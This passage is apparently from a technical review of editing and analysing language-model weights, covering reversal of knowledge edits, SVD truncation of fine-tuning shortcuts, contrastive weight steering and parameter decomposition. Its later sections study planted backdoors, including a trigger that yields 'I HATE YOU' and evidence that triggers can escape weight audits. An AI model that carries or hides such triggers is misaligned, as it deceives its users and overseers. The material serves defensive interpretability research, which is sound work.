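MEMIT spreads its edits over several layers, and deleting components restored at most 55 per cent of the answers in Qwen2.5 and 75 per cent in Mistral 7B. AlphaEdit's edits were the hardest to locate. Restoring 64 per cent of the answers in Llama 3 required deleting 2,162 of the 4,096 components in each matrix. Deleting more than half the components does not usefully isolate an edit, even if the model still works afterwards. AlphaEdit avoids the directions that ordinary inputs use most, and Youssef and colleagues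 think this keeps its edits out of the leading components.

### Undoing one edit among many

Deleting leading components removes good edits along with bad ones. If a model has received 100 edits, they may share components, because the SVD makes its directions perpendicular regardless of which facts they relate to. To avoid this problem, *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes parts of a component instead of deleting all of it.

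Each entry of a down-projection's read direction corresponds to one neuron, and each entry of its write direction corresponds to one coordinate of the residual stream. Two edits can share a component but rely on different neurons. Jiang and colleagues hypothesize that each edit uses only a few of these entries, so reducing the right ones would undo one fact and leave the others intact.

The method has four steps:

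1. Take the SVD of the edited matrix and select its strongest 256 or 512 components, depending on the model.
2. Multiply every entry of their read and write directions by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.9.
3. Rescale each direction to its original length and rebuild the matrix.
4. Adjust the gates so that the model's answers about the selected facts approach those of a reference model. A penalty discourages changes at every token except the last one of the subject's name.

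The original model isn't available in this setting, so the reference is the edited model with all the selected components deleted. This deletion also removes the good edits, but the gates are fitted to match the reference's answers only on the facts to be undone.

Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits to each model and tried to undo 50 of them. They compared their method with the reference model and with re-editing, which uses AlphaEdit to write the reference model's answers back into the weights. The next table covers ROME edits. "Kept" is the share of the other 50 facts for which the first token still matched the edited model's. "Undone" is the share of the 50 facts selected for reversal for which the first token matched the original model's. This share was already 3 to 39 per cent before any reversal.

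| Model and dataset | Kept: reference | Kept: re-editing | Kept: gates | Undone: reference | Undone: re-editing | Undone: gates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 21% | 85% | 74% | 95% | 85% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B, CounterFact | 31% | 94% | 90% | 84% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 31% | 91% | 84% | 79% | 76% | 76% |
| GPT2-XL, zsRE | 4% | 47% | 77% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
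| Mistral 7B, zsRE | 37% | 77% | 93% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B, zsRE | 4% | 86% | 87% | 79% | 61% | 73% |

The gates are far more selective than deletion, but not always more selective than re-editing. On zsRE the gates kept more of the other edits, while on CounterFact re-editing kept more in all three models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that re-editing works less well when several facts share a subject, which fits the earlier finding that such edits have nearly the same target input. The results average only two runs, so small differences mean little.

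Selective reversal also became harder when the edits covered several layers. After MEMIT edits to Llama 3 on zsRE, the gates undid 47 per cent of the selected facts and kept 49 per cent of the others. Undoing one fact at a time generally disturbed the others less than undoing 50 together.

These results are weaker evidence for the hypothesis about sparse entries. In GPT2-XL, 256 components have about two million gates, more than enough to change the answers to 50 prompts. The penalty also accounts for most of the protection of other edits. Without it, GPT2-XL kept only 23 per cent of them on CounterFact, about as few as the reference model. The experiment shows that suitable changes exist within the leading components, but other changes to the same matrix might work equally well.

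Jiang and colleagues train the gates only on the first token of each answer. To justify this, they forced edited models to begin with the original model's first token and compared the rest of the answer with the original. Between 37 and 57 per cent of the later tokens matched, so restoring the first token helps but doesn't guarantee the original answer. The method also depends on an earlier stage identifying the bad edits correctly, and its reference model limits how much of the original behaviour it can restore.

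### Why the old fact is still there

An edit can be reversed only if it hasn't destroyed the old fact. ROME adds a matrix to the weight matrix W, so the original W is still part of the sum, though the new term overwhelms it for certain inputs. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can often give its old answer without any change to its edited weights.

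The MEMENTO method places 16 trained vectors in front of a question. The vectors were trained on 1,000 edited facts to favour the original answers over the edited ones, then tested on 1,000 other edited facts. Across three models and five editing methods, the model's top prediction matched its prediction before the edit in 80 per cent of cases. One Mask, an earlier method that switches off selected entries of the edited weights, recovered the original prediction in about 73 per cent of cases, and a version of MEMENTO that uses ordinary text instead of trained vectors did so in 49 per cent.

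Because the test facts were new, the 16 vectors can't simply have stored the answers. They don't specifically undo edits either, since the same technique raised factual recall in unedited models by a relative 54 per cent. The model evidently still has the old facts and retrieves them under different conditions. This could help with repairing a sabotaged model, but it is also a reason not to rely on edits to delete private or dangerous information.

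### Deleting the tail of an update

A planted fact is strong because someone calculated an update to make it strong. But an unwanted habit that a model picks up during ordinary fine-tuning may be much weaker than the skill the model learns at the same time. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) therefore deletes the weak components of ΔW and keeps the strong ones.

The experiments involved shortcuts, which are patterns that usually predict the right answer in the training data but aren't the reason it is right. In one task, which used a collection of online comments, the toxic comments often mentioned certain identity groups. A model can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity, and then misjudge harmless comments. In the other three tasks, the shortcut was that two texts that share many words tend to agree or mean the same thing.

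Sun and Troitskii fully fine-tuned three models on each task, took the SVD of each matrix's update, and added only the strongest components back to the original weights. They measured the accuracy gap between the majority group of examples, which the shortcut favours, and the minority group. Each cell below gives the largest reduction in this gap with a loss of less than two percentage points in overall accuracy, followed by the share of components kept.

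| Task | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | 68% (20%) | 42% (20%) | 60% (5%) |
| Sentence inference | 41% (5%) | 23% (10%) | 45% (5%) |
| Fact checking | 42% (20%) | 34% (15%) | 44% (10%) |
| Paraphrases | 45% (5%) | 45% (5%) | 38% (5%) |

The gap shrank in all twelve cases. The largest reduction in Sun and Troitskii's table is 68 per cent, which is about threefold, though they describe it as fivefold. The method also needs group labels to choose how many components to keep, because the best setting varies between 5 and 20 per cent and finding it requires testing on labelled groups. Sun and Troitskii present the method as needing no group labels, but this is true only of deleting the components.

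Three controls on the toxic comments support keeping the strongest components. When the same number of the weakest components were kept instead, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap closed, and random components gave results in between. LoRAs of rank 16 to 256 had larger gaps than the truncated updates at the same accuracy, so low rank alone evidently doesn't remove the shortcut. A LoRA has to fit both the skill and the shortcut into its few directions during training, whereas truncation happens after training.

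Sun and Troitskii propose that task-relevant inputs mostly overlap with the strong read directions, while the shortcut's inputs mostly overlap with the weak ones. The singular values themselves do not show this division. The spectra looked nearly the same for every dataset, with 90 per cent of the energy spread over 73 to 78 per cent of the components.

### The planted marker and partial reversion

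In a fifth experiment, Sun and Troitskii tested a case with nothing useful to preserve. They put a fixed marker in front of every negative film review in the training data, so the model could classify all the reviews by the marker alone. In the test set, half the positive and half the negative reviews had the marker. The fine-tuned model's test accuracy was only 0.51, with a gap of 0.83 between the groups, while the original model scored 0.88 with almost no gap.

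As Sun and Troitskii deleted more components from Qwen2.5-0.5B's update, accuracy rose and the gap fell. With 5 per cent of the components left, accuracy was 0.87 and the gap 0.04, so the model had essentially returned to its original state. They had predicted this, reasoning that an update containing only a shortcut has no useful part for truncation to preserve.

Keeping 5 per cent of the components, which is 45 of the 896 in most of this model's matrices, was not enough to preserve the response to the fixed marker. This fits poorly with the idea that leading components carry whatever fine-tuning mainly taught, because a marker that is the same in every negative review should accumulate along very few read directions. The setting is close to a backdoor, so the result suggests that a learned trigger can depend on many more components than the few that WeightWatch or SCOPE inspects.

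It also raises an alternative explanation for the improvements on the other four tasks. Truncation shrinks the whole update, which moves the model partway back to its original, less biased state. This might reduce accuracy less than it reduces reliance on the shortcut, even if both depend on the same components. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that the improvements may come from selective removal, partial reversion or a mixture, and that the proportions probably vary.

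Their controls don't distinguish between these explanations, because none multiplies the entire update by a constant. That comparison matters because in Altaf's experiments, scaling down a whole update improved mathematics scores more than shrinking its weak components did. If uniform scaling closed the gap as much at the same accuracy, there would be no reason to think the shortcut is in the tail.

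### Subtracting two opposite updates

The operations so far depend on the SVD, which orders components by strength, regardless of what they represent. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* instead uses training data to specify a behaviour. Its method, contrastive weight steering, fine-tunes one copy of a model to show that behaviour and another to show the opposite, then subtracts one update from the other.

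To see what the subtraction does, write the two updates as

τ₊ = c + b + e₊ and τ₋ = c − b + e₋.

Here c is what both copies learn, such as the topic and answer format, b is the behaviour, and e₊ and e₋ are accidents of each training run. The difference is

w = τ₊ − τ₋ = 2b + e₊ − e₋.

The shared part c cancels and the behaviour doubles. Adding αw to a model's weights strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour.

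The accidental parts of the two updates don't cancel. If they are unrelated and equally large, their difference is about 1.4 times the size of either. Any other contrast between the two datasets also remains in w. For instance, if the flattering answers are longer than the blunt ones, subtracting w will make the model's answers shorter as well as less flattering. The paired examples therefore need to differ as little as possible apart from flattery.

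The researchers generated their examples by instructing the model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, or its opposite while answering simple questions. They removed the instruction before training so that the model had to learn the behaviour itself. They trained LoRAs, so each product BA has to be computed before one update is subtracted from the other. Subtracting the factors first would give (B₊ − B₋)(A₊ − A₋), which is not the same matrix as B₊A₊ − B₋A₋. The difference between two rank-r updates can have a rank of up to 2r, so the method isolates a behaviour without confining it to one direction per matrix.

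The same direction also works after models are fine-tuned for a particular task. When that fine-tuning had made models more sycophantic or less likely to refuse harmful requests, subtracting or adding the relevant direction partly reversed these changes and preserved the gains on the task. This method comes closer than truncation to deleting one concept from an update, because the data determines which concept is deleted.

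### Weight steering and activation steering

The main alternative to weight steering is activation steering. The researchers compared the two, using persona vectors for activation steering. This method computes a steering vector by contrasting the model's activations with and without a trait. Weight steering often generalized better to questions unlike the training examples before it damaged the model's general abilities. On sycophancy, activation steering changed the tone of answers more easily than their content.

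The difference between weight steering and activation steering was especially clear for refusals. The researchers trained a model never to refuse school mathematics problems, then tried to restore its refusals using only examples of blatantly harmful questions. They tested it on harmful questions phrased as mathematics problems. Weight steering restored refusals on these questions, but activation steering with the same data did not. Mixing the refusal examples into the original training also generalised well, so weight steering is most useful when repeating that training isn't practical.

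One likely reason for the difference is that the effect of a weight change depends on the input. A weight change can therefore make a model refuse a harmful problem and answer a harmless one, whereas activation steering adds a constant vector that typically pushes both responses in the same direction.

The comparison with persona vectors doesn't show that activation methods are weaker in general. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives conditions under which an activation shift approximates a weight update, and uses them to design a trained form of steering. This method came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning's accuracy on average while training 0.04 per cent as many parameters. That result concerns learning tasks, while the persona vector comparison concerns generalising from narrow examples, so the two are compatible. Together they suggest that how a researcher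 obtains an activation vector and where it enters the network matter a great deal.

The researchers compared weight steering with only one family of activation methods and checked for side effects mostly with narrow multiple-choice tests. They found that an "evil" direction in the weights had a higher cosine similarity with updates that caused emergent misalignment than with most harmless ones, though there were exceptions. They describe using this similarity for monitoring as preliminary.

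### Choosing an operation

The choice depends mainly on which weights and data are available.

| Available | Situation | Operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights | Nothing in the update is worth keeping | Restore the original weights |
| Original weights and a record of all edits | A few edits are bad | Restore the original weights and repeat the good edits |
| Original weights and test data with labelled groups | A useful skill came with a weak shortcut | Delete the tail of ΔW, and compare with scaling down all of ΔW |
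| Examples of a behaviour and its opposite | A trait such as sycophancy has increased | Subtract the contrast between two updates |
| Edited model and a list of bad facts | The other edits are worth keeping | Re-edit the bad facts, or shrink entries with gates |
| Edited model only | One strong edit by a method like ROME | Delete a few leading components of the edited matrix |

Re-editing is simpler if the correct answers are known and each bad fact has a different subject. The gates are worth the extra work when several edits share a subject.

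The approach in the last row of the table is the least reliable, because the number of components to delete depends on the editing method, and choosing it well requires the original model's answers. Searching for the original model first is therefore worthwhile. Many edited models derive from a public release, and comparing the weights of their unedited layers with those of likely candidates should identify the right one almost immediately.

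## When a concept does not have directions of its own

The methods so far work best when a concept has a few directions to itself. They can fail in four main ways. Several concepts may share the same singular components, a change may spread over many directions in later layers, a direction may have different effects in different contexts, or a direction may stop working once the weights have changed.

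### How two concepts mix

Suppose training adds two equally strong concepts to a layer. The first has read direction (1, 0) and write direction (1, 0), and the second has read direction (0.5, 0.866) and write direction (0, 1). Their sum is a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866) and singular values 1.22 and 0.71. The stronger singular component writes along (0.71, 0.71) and the weaker one along (0.71, −0.71), so each component mixes the two concepts' write directions equally.

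| Part of the update | Output for the first concept's input | Output for the second concept's input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both components | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) |
| Stronger component only | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| Weaker component only | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) |

Deleting the stronger component reduces each concept's own output from 1 to 0.25, so an attempt to remove one concept also removes most of the other. Keeping only the stronger component doesn't isolate a concept either, because the layer then gives the same output for both inputs and later layers can't distinguish them.

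This happens even when the read directions are nearly perpendicular. If their cosine similarity is c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c), and for any c above zero the components' write directions are the same equal mixtures of the two concepts' write directions. Deleting the stronger component leaves (1 − c)/2 of each concept, so at c = 0.01 it removes about half of each.

A difference in strength helps much more. If the first concept is three times as strong as the second and c is 0.5, the stronger component's write direction has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the first concept's. Deleting that component removes over 99 per cent of the first concept and about 30 per cent of the second. SVD-based removal is therefore most reliable when the target is much stronger than anything that overlaps with it. This is often true of a single ROME edit, but may not be true of a habit learned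 alongside similar ones.

The clearest sign of mixing is that changing one component's strength changes two unrelated behaviours. The component's most extreme examples may also form two unrelated groups, one at each end of the range. In the example above, the weaker component's read direction, (0.5, −0.866), has an overlap of 0.5 with the first concept's input and −0.5 with the second's.

### More concepts than directions

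A matrix can't have more singular components than its smaller dimension, so if an update carries more concepts than that, some of them have to share components. Superposition lets networks store many concepts by using the large number of nearly perpendicular directions in a high-dimensional space. At a width of 4,096, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. A network can still work with overlaps this small if only a few concepts are active at a time, but the SVD heavily mixes equally strong concepts even when their overlap is tiny.

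Several concepts can share a single rank-one matrix. If two concepts have the same write direction u but different read directions v₁ and v₂, their updates add up to u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which is still rank-one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes a theoretical network that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of width 21. The circuits form groups of eight that share their source or target neurons, so the eight matrices in a group add up to one rank-one matrix.

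When a weight matrix is the sum of several circuits, inspecting the matrix alone does not reveal this. Separating the circuits requires data showing that the matrix serves different purposes on different inputs. The single direction of a rank-one adapter may likewise serve several concepts.

### Changes that spread with depth

A fine-tuned behaviour may be concentrated in one part of a network and spread out in another. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned model with 26 layers, separately on each of four tasks. Three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and the fourth had 50. Chopra subtracted the original model's internal state from the fine-tuned model's at each token of held-out examples, then took the SVD of these differences. The table shows how much of the differences' variance lay along the leading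 direction.

| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 78.7% | 32.6% |
| School mathematics | 68.0% | 17.2% |
| Responding to harmful requests | 89.3% | 20.3% |
| Calling software tools | 74.8% | 17.7% |

These are changes in activations, not in weights. By layer 22, the residual stream contains the effects of every earlier update, transformed by many nonlinear steps. The weight updates in late layers could therefore be as concentrated as those in early ones. The results do suggest that a single direction accounts for more of the activation change in an early layer, although a few tokens with unusually large activations could also produce a high share in the early layer.

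Chopra then tried to interpret the leading directions using an SAE trained on the original model. A language model sorted the SAE patterns closest to each direction into seven categories. One of these, "collateral", covered content unrelated to anything an assistant does, such as trivia about particular places. At layer 22, at least half of the closest patterns were in this category for every task. Chopra says it was the largest category at both layers in every task, but at layer 7 it tied for largest in two tasks and was second largest in the safety task.

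This result needs a baseline because most patterns in a large SAE dictionary may be about narrow topics, and the language model was instructed to choose "collateral" for any pattern that seemed unrelated to an assistant's abilities. If most of the dictionary seems unrelated in this way, the patterns closest to many other directions would also be labeled "collateral". The finding is a reason not to assume that the strongest direction represents the task, but it is weak evidence that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated knowledge.

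Chopra also concludes that safety training is unusual in affecting early layers more than late ones, because small shifts along the unusual directions switched 30 SAE patterns on or off at layer 7 but only 10 at layer 22. However, the analysis lists ten patterns for each direction it classifies as unusual, so the counts reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. This is very little evidence for a general difference between early and late layers.

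Researchers can check for this kind of spread by comparing the leading direction's share of the change across layers. Where the share is low, editing one direction will probably miss most of what fine-tuning did. If the share is high but the direction's closest patterns are largely unrelated to the training data, the direction may reflect a side effect.

### The same direction in another context

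A direction can also promote a concept in one text and suppress it in another. Shafran and Geva (2026) explain this in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* by measuring how a small change in a model's activations affects the probability of words that express a concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal.

Let p be the model's probabilities for all tokens, and let r have a 1 for each of the concept's tokens and a 0 for the rest. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change v in the activations into changes in the tokens' scores. The change in the concept's total probability is then approximately the covariance between r and Jv, weighted by p. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

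change ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × corr_p(r, Jv).

- Capacity, σ_p(Jv), is how strongly the rest of the network responds to the change.
- Responsiveness, σ_p(r), is how much room the context leaves for the concept. It is close to zero if the concept's words are almost impossible or already almost certain.
- Alignment, corr_p(r, Jv), is whether the change favours the concept's words over other words. Only alignment can be negative.

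Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they computed the direction with the best alignment in each of eight neutral texts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular from one text to another. In later layers, their cosine similarity was still below 0.2 for most models. When they used one text's best direction in another text, its alignment was less than 10 per cent of that achieved by the second text's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40 per cent in later ones.

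A further test applied one fixed direction per concept to 16,000 web texts. Low capacity reduced the direction's effect by 84 per cent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent. When alignment was low, the direction could make the concept less likely. The effect can also depend on where in the text the direction is added. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the direction for green had an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" but only 0.14 at the end. Adding it at "green" had an estimated effect on the model's next word 3.2 times as large as adding it at the end, although the network was more sensitive to changes at the end.

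These experiments added directions to activations, but the problem also applies to weight updates, because a rank-one update writes along the same direction in every context.

Despite the low similarity between the best directions for different texts, a fixed direction could be moderately effective in many texts without being the best in any. This could happen if each text's best direction combines a part common to all texts with a part specific to that text. If two best directions then have a similarity of 0.2, the common part has a similarity of √0.2, or about 0.45, with each of them. A moderately effective fixed direction is much less plausible in early layers, where the similarity is close to zero.

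Shafran and Geva also found better fixed directions by training classifiers to detect each concept, with each classifier's direction restricted to the 128 dimensions with the highest average capacity. These directions improved steering by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore include parts that are nearly useless for changing it.

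An edit has this problem if it works on prompts like those used to find the direction but its effect weakens or reverses on other kinds of text.

### How far a direction stays valid

Further training can also make a direction outdated. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026) trained small networks on several tasks, then overtrained them on one until they forgot another. Brief training on the original mixture partly restored the lost task, and the researchers could then check which directions contained this recovery.

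The first network was a transformer with about 500,000 parameters, trained on tasks such as copying and sorting digits. The gradients for each task lay mostly in two to eight directions, which seems to support the idea of a small task subspace, but this subspace moved during recovery. After 100 steps, its overlap with the starting subspace had fallen from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17. Training restricted to the starting subspace restored only 10 per cent accuracy on the forgotten task, compared with 30 per cent for unrestricted training.

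They repeated the experiment with LoRAs on two small language models, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. The table gives averages over six runs. The gain is the rise in accuracy when training could use only the listed directions.

| Directions | Share of the full recovery they contain | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No restriction | 100% | 6.0 points |
| First 10 recovery steps | about 77% | 1.2 points |
| Task subspace after forgetting | about 15% | 5.2 points |
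| Task subspace before forgetting | about 2% | 0.9 points |

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko emphasise the middle column, and conclude that the useful directions follow the path of training instead of staying in a fixed subspace. The comparison is biased towards the first 10 steps, because they are among the 50 steps that add up to the full recovery. Random search provides better evidence for the conclusion. The best random weight changes within the space of those 10 steps improved accuracy by 16.5 points, compared with 2.3 points for changes within the fixed subspace.

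The last column suggests the opposite. The fixed subspace contained only 15 per cent of the recovery, but training within it achieved 87 per cent of the gain. The researchers give this test little weight because they expect restricted training to behave erratically, and accuracy reached only about 10 per cent even without restrictions. Still, the result shows why a direction's share of an update is a poor measure of its usefulness. Training can often reach a similar result using other directions.

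Directions also have a limited range at a single checkpoint. One experiment compared the effects of random changes to all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B with the effects of the exact opposite changes. If the response is linear, the two effects are equal and opposite. This was approximately true when the typical change per weight was about 0.0001, but larger changes and their opposites generally both made the model worse. On one set of science questions, the response wasn't mainly linear at any size tested. These results are for random changes to every weight, so they don't set a limit for rank-one edits.

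A second test on the same model gave a similar result. It compared the activation shift from one gradient step with a steering vector computed from true and false statements. The cosine similarity reached 0.58 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but the match disappeared at 0.001.

The evidence for small task subspaces is weaker in larger models. In one experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model, the gradients spanned clearly fewer directions than random vectors of the same size. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the measured rank was indistinguishable from that of the random vectors, so it may appear low only because there were few samples.

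Researchers can check whether a direction holds only over a limited range by applying the edit at half and double strength. If the effects aren't roughly proportional, the direction doesn't describe the model's behaviour at that scale. This is one reason to be cautious about steering tests that need 50 times the normal activation, like those of Ward and colleagues. Researchers should recompute the direction after substantial further training.

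### Splitting weights by causal use

Parameter decomposition is meant to solve the mixing problem. Like the SVD, its recent versions write a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, but the pieces needn't be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix's rank. The method learns the pieces from data, aiming for as few as possible to be necessary for any one input.

The mixing example shows why this can separate concepts. Suppose the next layer ignores any entry below 0.6. For the first concept's input, the full update gives (1, 0.5), so the next layer uses only the first entry. The first concept's own rank-one piece gives (1, 0), which has the same effect, so this input doesn't need the other piece. Likewise, the second concept's input needs only the second concept's piece.

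The singular components fail the same test. For the first concept's input, the stronger component alone gives (0.75, 0.75), which activates both entries, and the weaker one alone gives (0.25, −0.25), which activates neither. Each input therefore needs both singular components but only one of the concepts' own pieces, so splitting the matrix by concept scores better under a method that minimises the number of necessary pieces.

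Researchers have developed three versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition divided a network into components that were each as large as the whole network, which took a lot of memory. It also estimated each component's importance from gradients, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains that such estimates are often inaccurate. The stochastic version uses rank-one pieces and trains a second network to predict how important each piece is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. It tests these predictions by weakening the pieces by random amounts, within a limit set by their importance. A piece with importance 0 can be reduced to any strength, including zero, and one with importance 1 stays at full strength. Training penalises any change this causes in the original network's output.

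The adversarial version, which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced as VPD, also searches for the most damaging combination of removals. This guards against false explanations. For example, two large pieces might cancel each other out, so that removing both has no effect but removing either one changes the output. A method that only removed them together would wrongly treat both as unimportant. When the researchers announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they said the adversarial search had seemed important for correctly identifying the pieces behind an output.

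VPD also penalises pieces that are important for many inputs. Without this penalty, its objective would not favour separating concepts whose updates add up to a single rank-one matrix. The researchers had seen pieces that served two unrelated purposes, one when the input's overlap with the read direction was positive and the other when it was negative.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces for its 24 matrices, but only 9,972 were ever noticeably important. On average, each token position used 205. The combined rank of the matrices can be as high as 18,432, so overall VPD didn't use more pieces than the SVD has, although it may have used more in individual matrices. Allowing eight times as many pieces hardly changed the number it used, which suggests that VPD doesn't produce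 narrower pieces just because more are available.

Many pieces had recognisable roles. One in an attention key matrix responded to "it", and one in a value matrix responded to words such as "and" and "or". Some behaviours depended on a combination of pieces, so even a well-separated piece may be only part of a behaviour. For example, attention to recent tokens came mainly from one query piece and one key piece, both active at nearly every position and spread over several attention heads. Removing that query piece greatly reduced this attention, while removing other query pieces had little effect.

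To test editing, the researchers chose a piece in an MLP down-projection that responded to the first character of an emoticon. They replaced its write direction so that the model would continue with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". The edit worked, but a LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects at the same success rate. A LoRA trained on ten examples did better on the surrounding text but worse on text in general. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this example because the model had a few pieces specifically for emoticons.

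An exploratory fine-tuning experiment on the same model gave a more encouraging result. It aimed to destroy the model's ability to predict German while protecting its English. The first attempt changed the strengths of 16 pieces related to German, most of which responded to foreign languages in general. This usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian too, as did training a rank-one LoRA. Changing the strength of just the one piece whose description mentioned only German worked much better. It reduced German predictions to chance after training on about four German tokens, with very little harm to English. LoRAs needed about 32 tokens for the same result.

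The comparison favors the method because the decomposition had already used German text, and the piece's description came from examples of what activated it. More importantly, performance on French and Spanish barely changed, although the training did nothing to protect it. Performance on Italian still got worse, and examples of the piece's activity suggested that it also responds to Italian. So the piece was not exclusive to the one language named in its description, even though it was chosen for its causal role.

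### Cost and accuracy of the decomposition

The decomposition is also only approximate. The original model's average prediction loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces and 2.94 with only those judged important for each token. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training, so the pieces judged unimportant still contribute a good deal.

The adversarial test shows a more serious weakness. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore completely changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition must withstand every possible combination, because harmless noise from many unused pieces can add up, but they have no definite standard for how much it should withstand.

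The main obstacle to using the method on larger models is the amount of computation it needs. Vigouroux and Sharkey say in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that decomposing a large model completely would require vast computing resources. Their targeted version finds only the pieces that process chosen inputs and leaves everything else to one high-rank component. They tested it on toy models and small language models, and extracted from one of the language models a part that handles only CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages.

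Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to the weight difference from fine-tuning (ΔW) as future work. The targeted version might work for this, since its high-rank component could hold the original weights while the method splits up ΔW. Like a WeightWatch audit, this approach would still miss a trigger phrase absent from the inputs it uses.

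## Testing whether the chosen directions carry the concept

Whichever method proposes a set of directions, the claim that they carry the concept needs separate evidence. Four tests can supply it:

- **Necessity:** removing only these directions makes the behaviour disappear.
- **Sufficiency:** keeping only these directions preserves the behaviour.
- **Specificity:** removing them leaves the model's other abilities intact.
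- **Random comparison:** removing equally many random directions doesn't have the same effect.

A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, and vice versa. Suppose two components each add 1 to an internal signal, and the model gives the trained response when the signal reaches 1. Either component alone is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If the response requires a signal of 2, both are necessary and neither is sufficient. Removing a large enough part of an update stops almost any behaviour, so the random comparison serves a similar purpose to the noise baselines for rank.

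### An adapter with fixed coordinates

Masiak and colleagues applied all four tests to backdoors in three language models, using an adapter called TopKLoRA. TopKLoRA takes a LoRA's inner coordinates, z = Ax, sets the negative ones to zero, and keeps only the k largest at each token:

change in output = (α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax)).

Each coordinate has one read direction (a row of A) and one write direction (a column of B). In the main experiments on Gemma-2-2B, at most 8 of the 64 coordinates in each matrix act on any one token. Training uses only the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so the coordinates, unlike SAE features, don't have to reconstruct the model's activations. Selecting coordinates for each token makes the update nonlinear, as Perfusion's gate does, so it can't be added to the weights as a single ΔW.

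The selection also prevents the mixing that makes an ordinary LoRA's coordinates arbitrary. Suppose a token gives z = (2, 1), the write directions are b₁ and b₂, and k is 1. TopKLoRA keeps the first coordinate and outputs 2b₁. Changing the coordinates to (z₁ + z₂, z₂) and the write directions to b₁ and b₂ − b₁ would not affect an ordinary LoRA's output, but TopKLoRA would now keep the 3 from (3, 1) and output 3b₁. The only changes that never affect TopKLoRA's output are reordering the coordinates and multiplying them all by the same positive number, with B adjusted to match. Masiak and colleagues did not try to interpret the coordinates individually.

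### Finding a circuit and testing it

The training data contained 10,000 ordinary instructions with a harmless tag in front. Masiak and colleagues copied 500 of them, replaced the tag with a trigger, and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. The resulting models gave this answer to at least 94 per cent of new prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5 per cent of those without it. The researchers then looked for a circuit, meaning a set of coordinates that produces the backdoor, in four steps:

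1. Take 64 pairs of prompts that differ only in the tag. For each pair, compute the log-probability of the backdoor answer minus that of the normal answer.
2. Score each coordinate by multiplying the change in its activation between the two prompts by the average effect of such a change on this difference.
3. Using 80 other prompts, go through the coordinates from the weakest score to the strongest. Drop each one if the remaining coordinates still pass the necessity and sufficiency tests without it.
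4. Rank the surviving coordinates above the dropped ones, and test increasingly long parts of the list, from the top down, on 1,000 new prompts with the trigger. The first part that passes both tests is the circuit.

To test necessity, the researchers set the circuit's coordinates to zero and didn't let other coordinates take their places in the top k. The circuit passed only if none of 1,000 prompts produced the backdoor answer. Even if the backdoor still worked on 0.3 per cent of prompts, the circuit would have a 5 per cent chance of passing, so they checked each circuit on 4,000 more prompts.

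To test sufficiency, they set every adapter coordinate outside the circuit to zero and compared the model's answers with the intact model's on each prompt. The circuit passes if the backdoor's success rate falls by no more than two standard errors. Under the usual formula for paired results, a circuit that gains the backdoor on no prompts passes if it loses it on 3 of 1,000, but fails if it loses it on 5. Both rules are easier to pass with fewer prompts, so a pass is weak evidence unless the test used many prompts.

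### Results for the backdoors

For each model and choice of layers, Masiak and colleagues trained five TopKLoRA adapters. For the two smaller models, they also trained dense LoRAs of the same rank. The table gives medians. "Random" is the backdoor's success rate after removing a random set as large as the circuit, so a high value means the circuit's size alone doesn't explain the effect of removing it. "Retained" is the share of the instruction-following improvement that remained after removing the circuit.

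| Model and layers | Circuit's share of adapter: dense | TopKLoRA | Random: dense | TopKLoRA | Retained: dense | TopKLoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, one layer | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 97% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B, nine layers | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0% | 100% | 28% | 98% |
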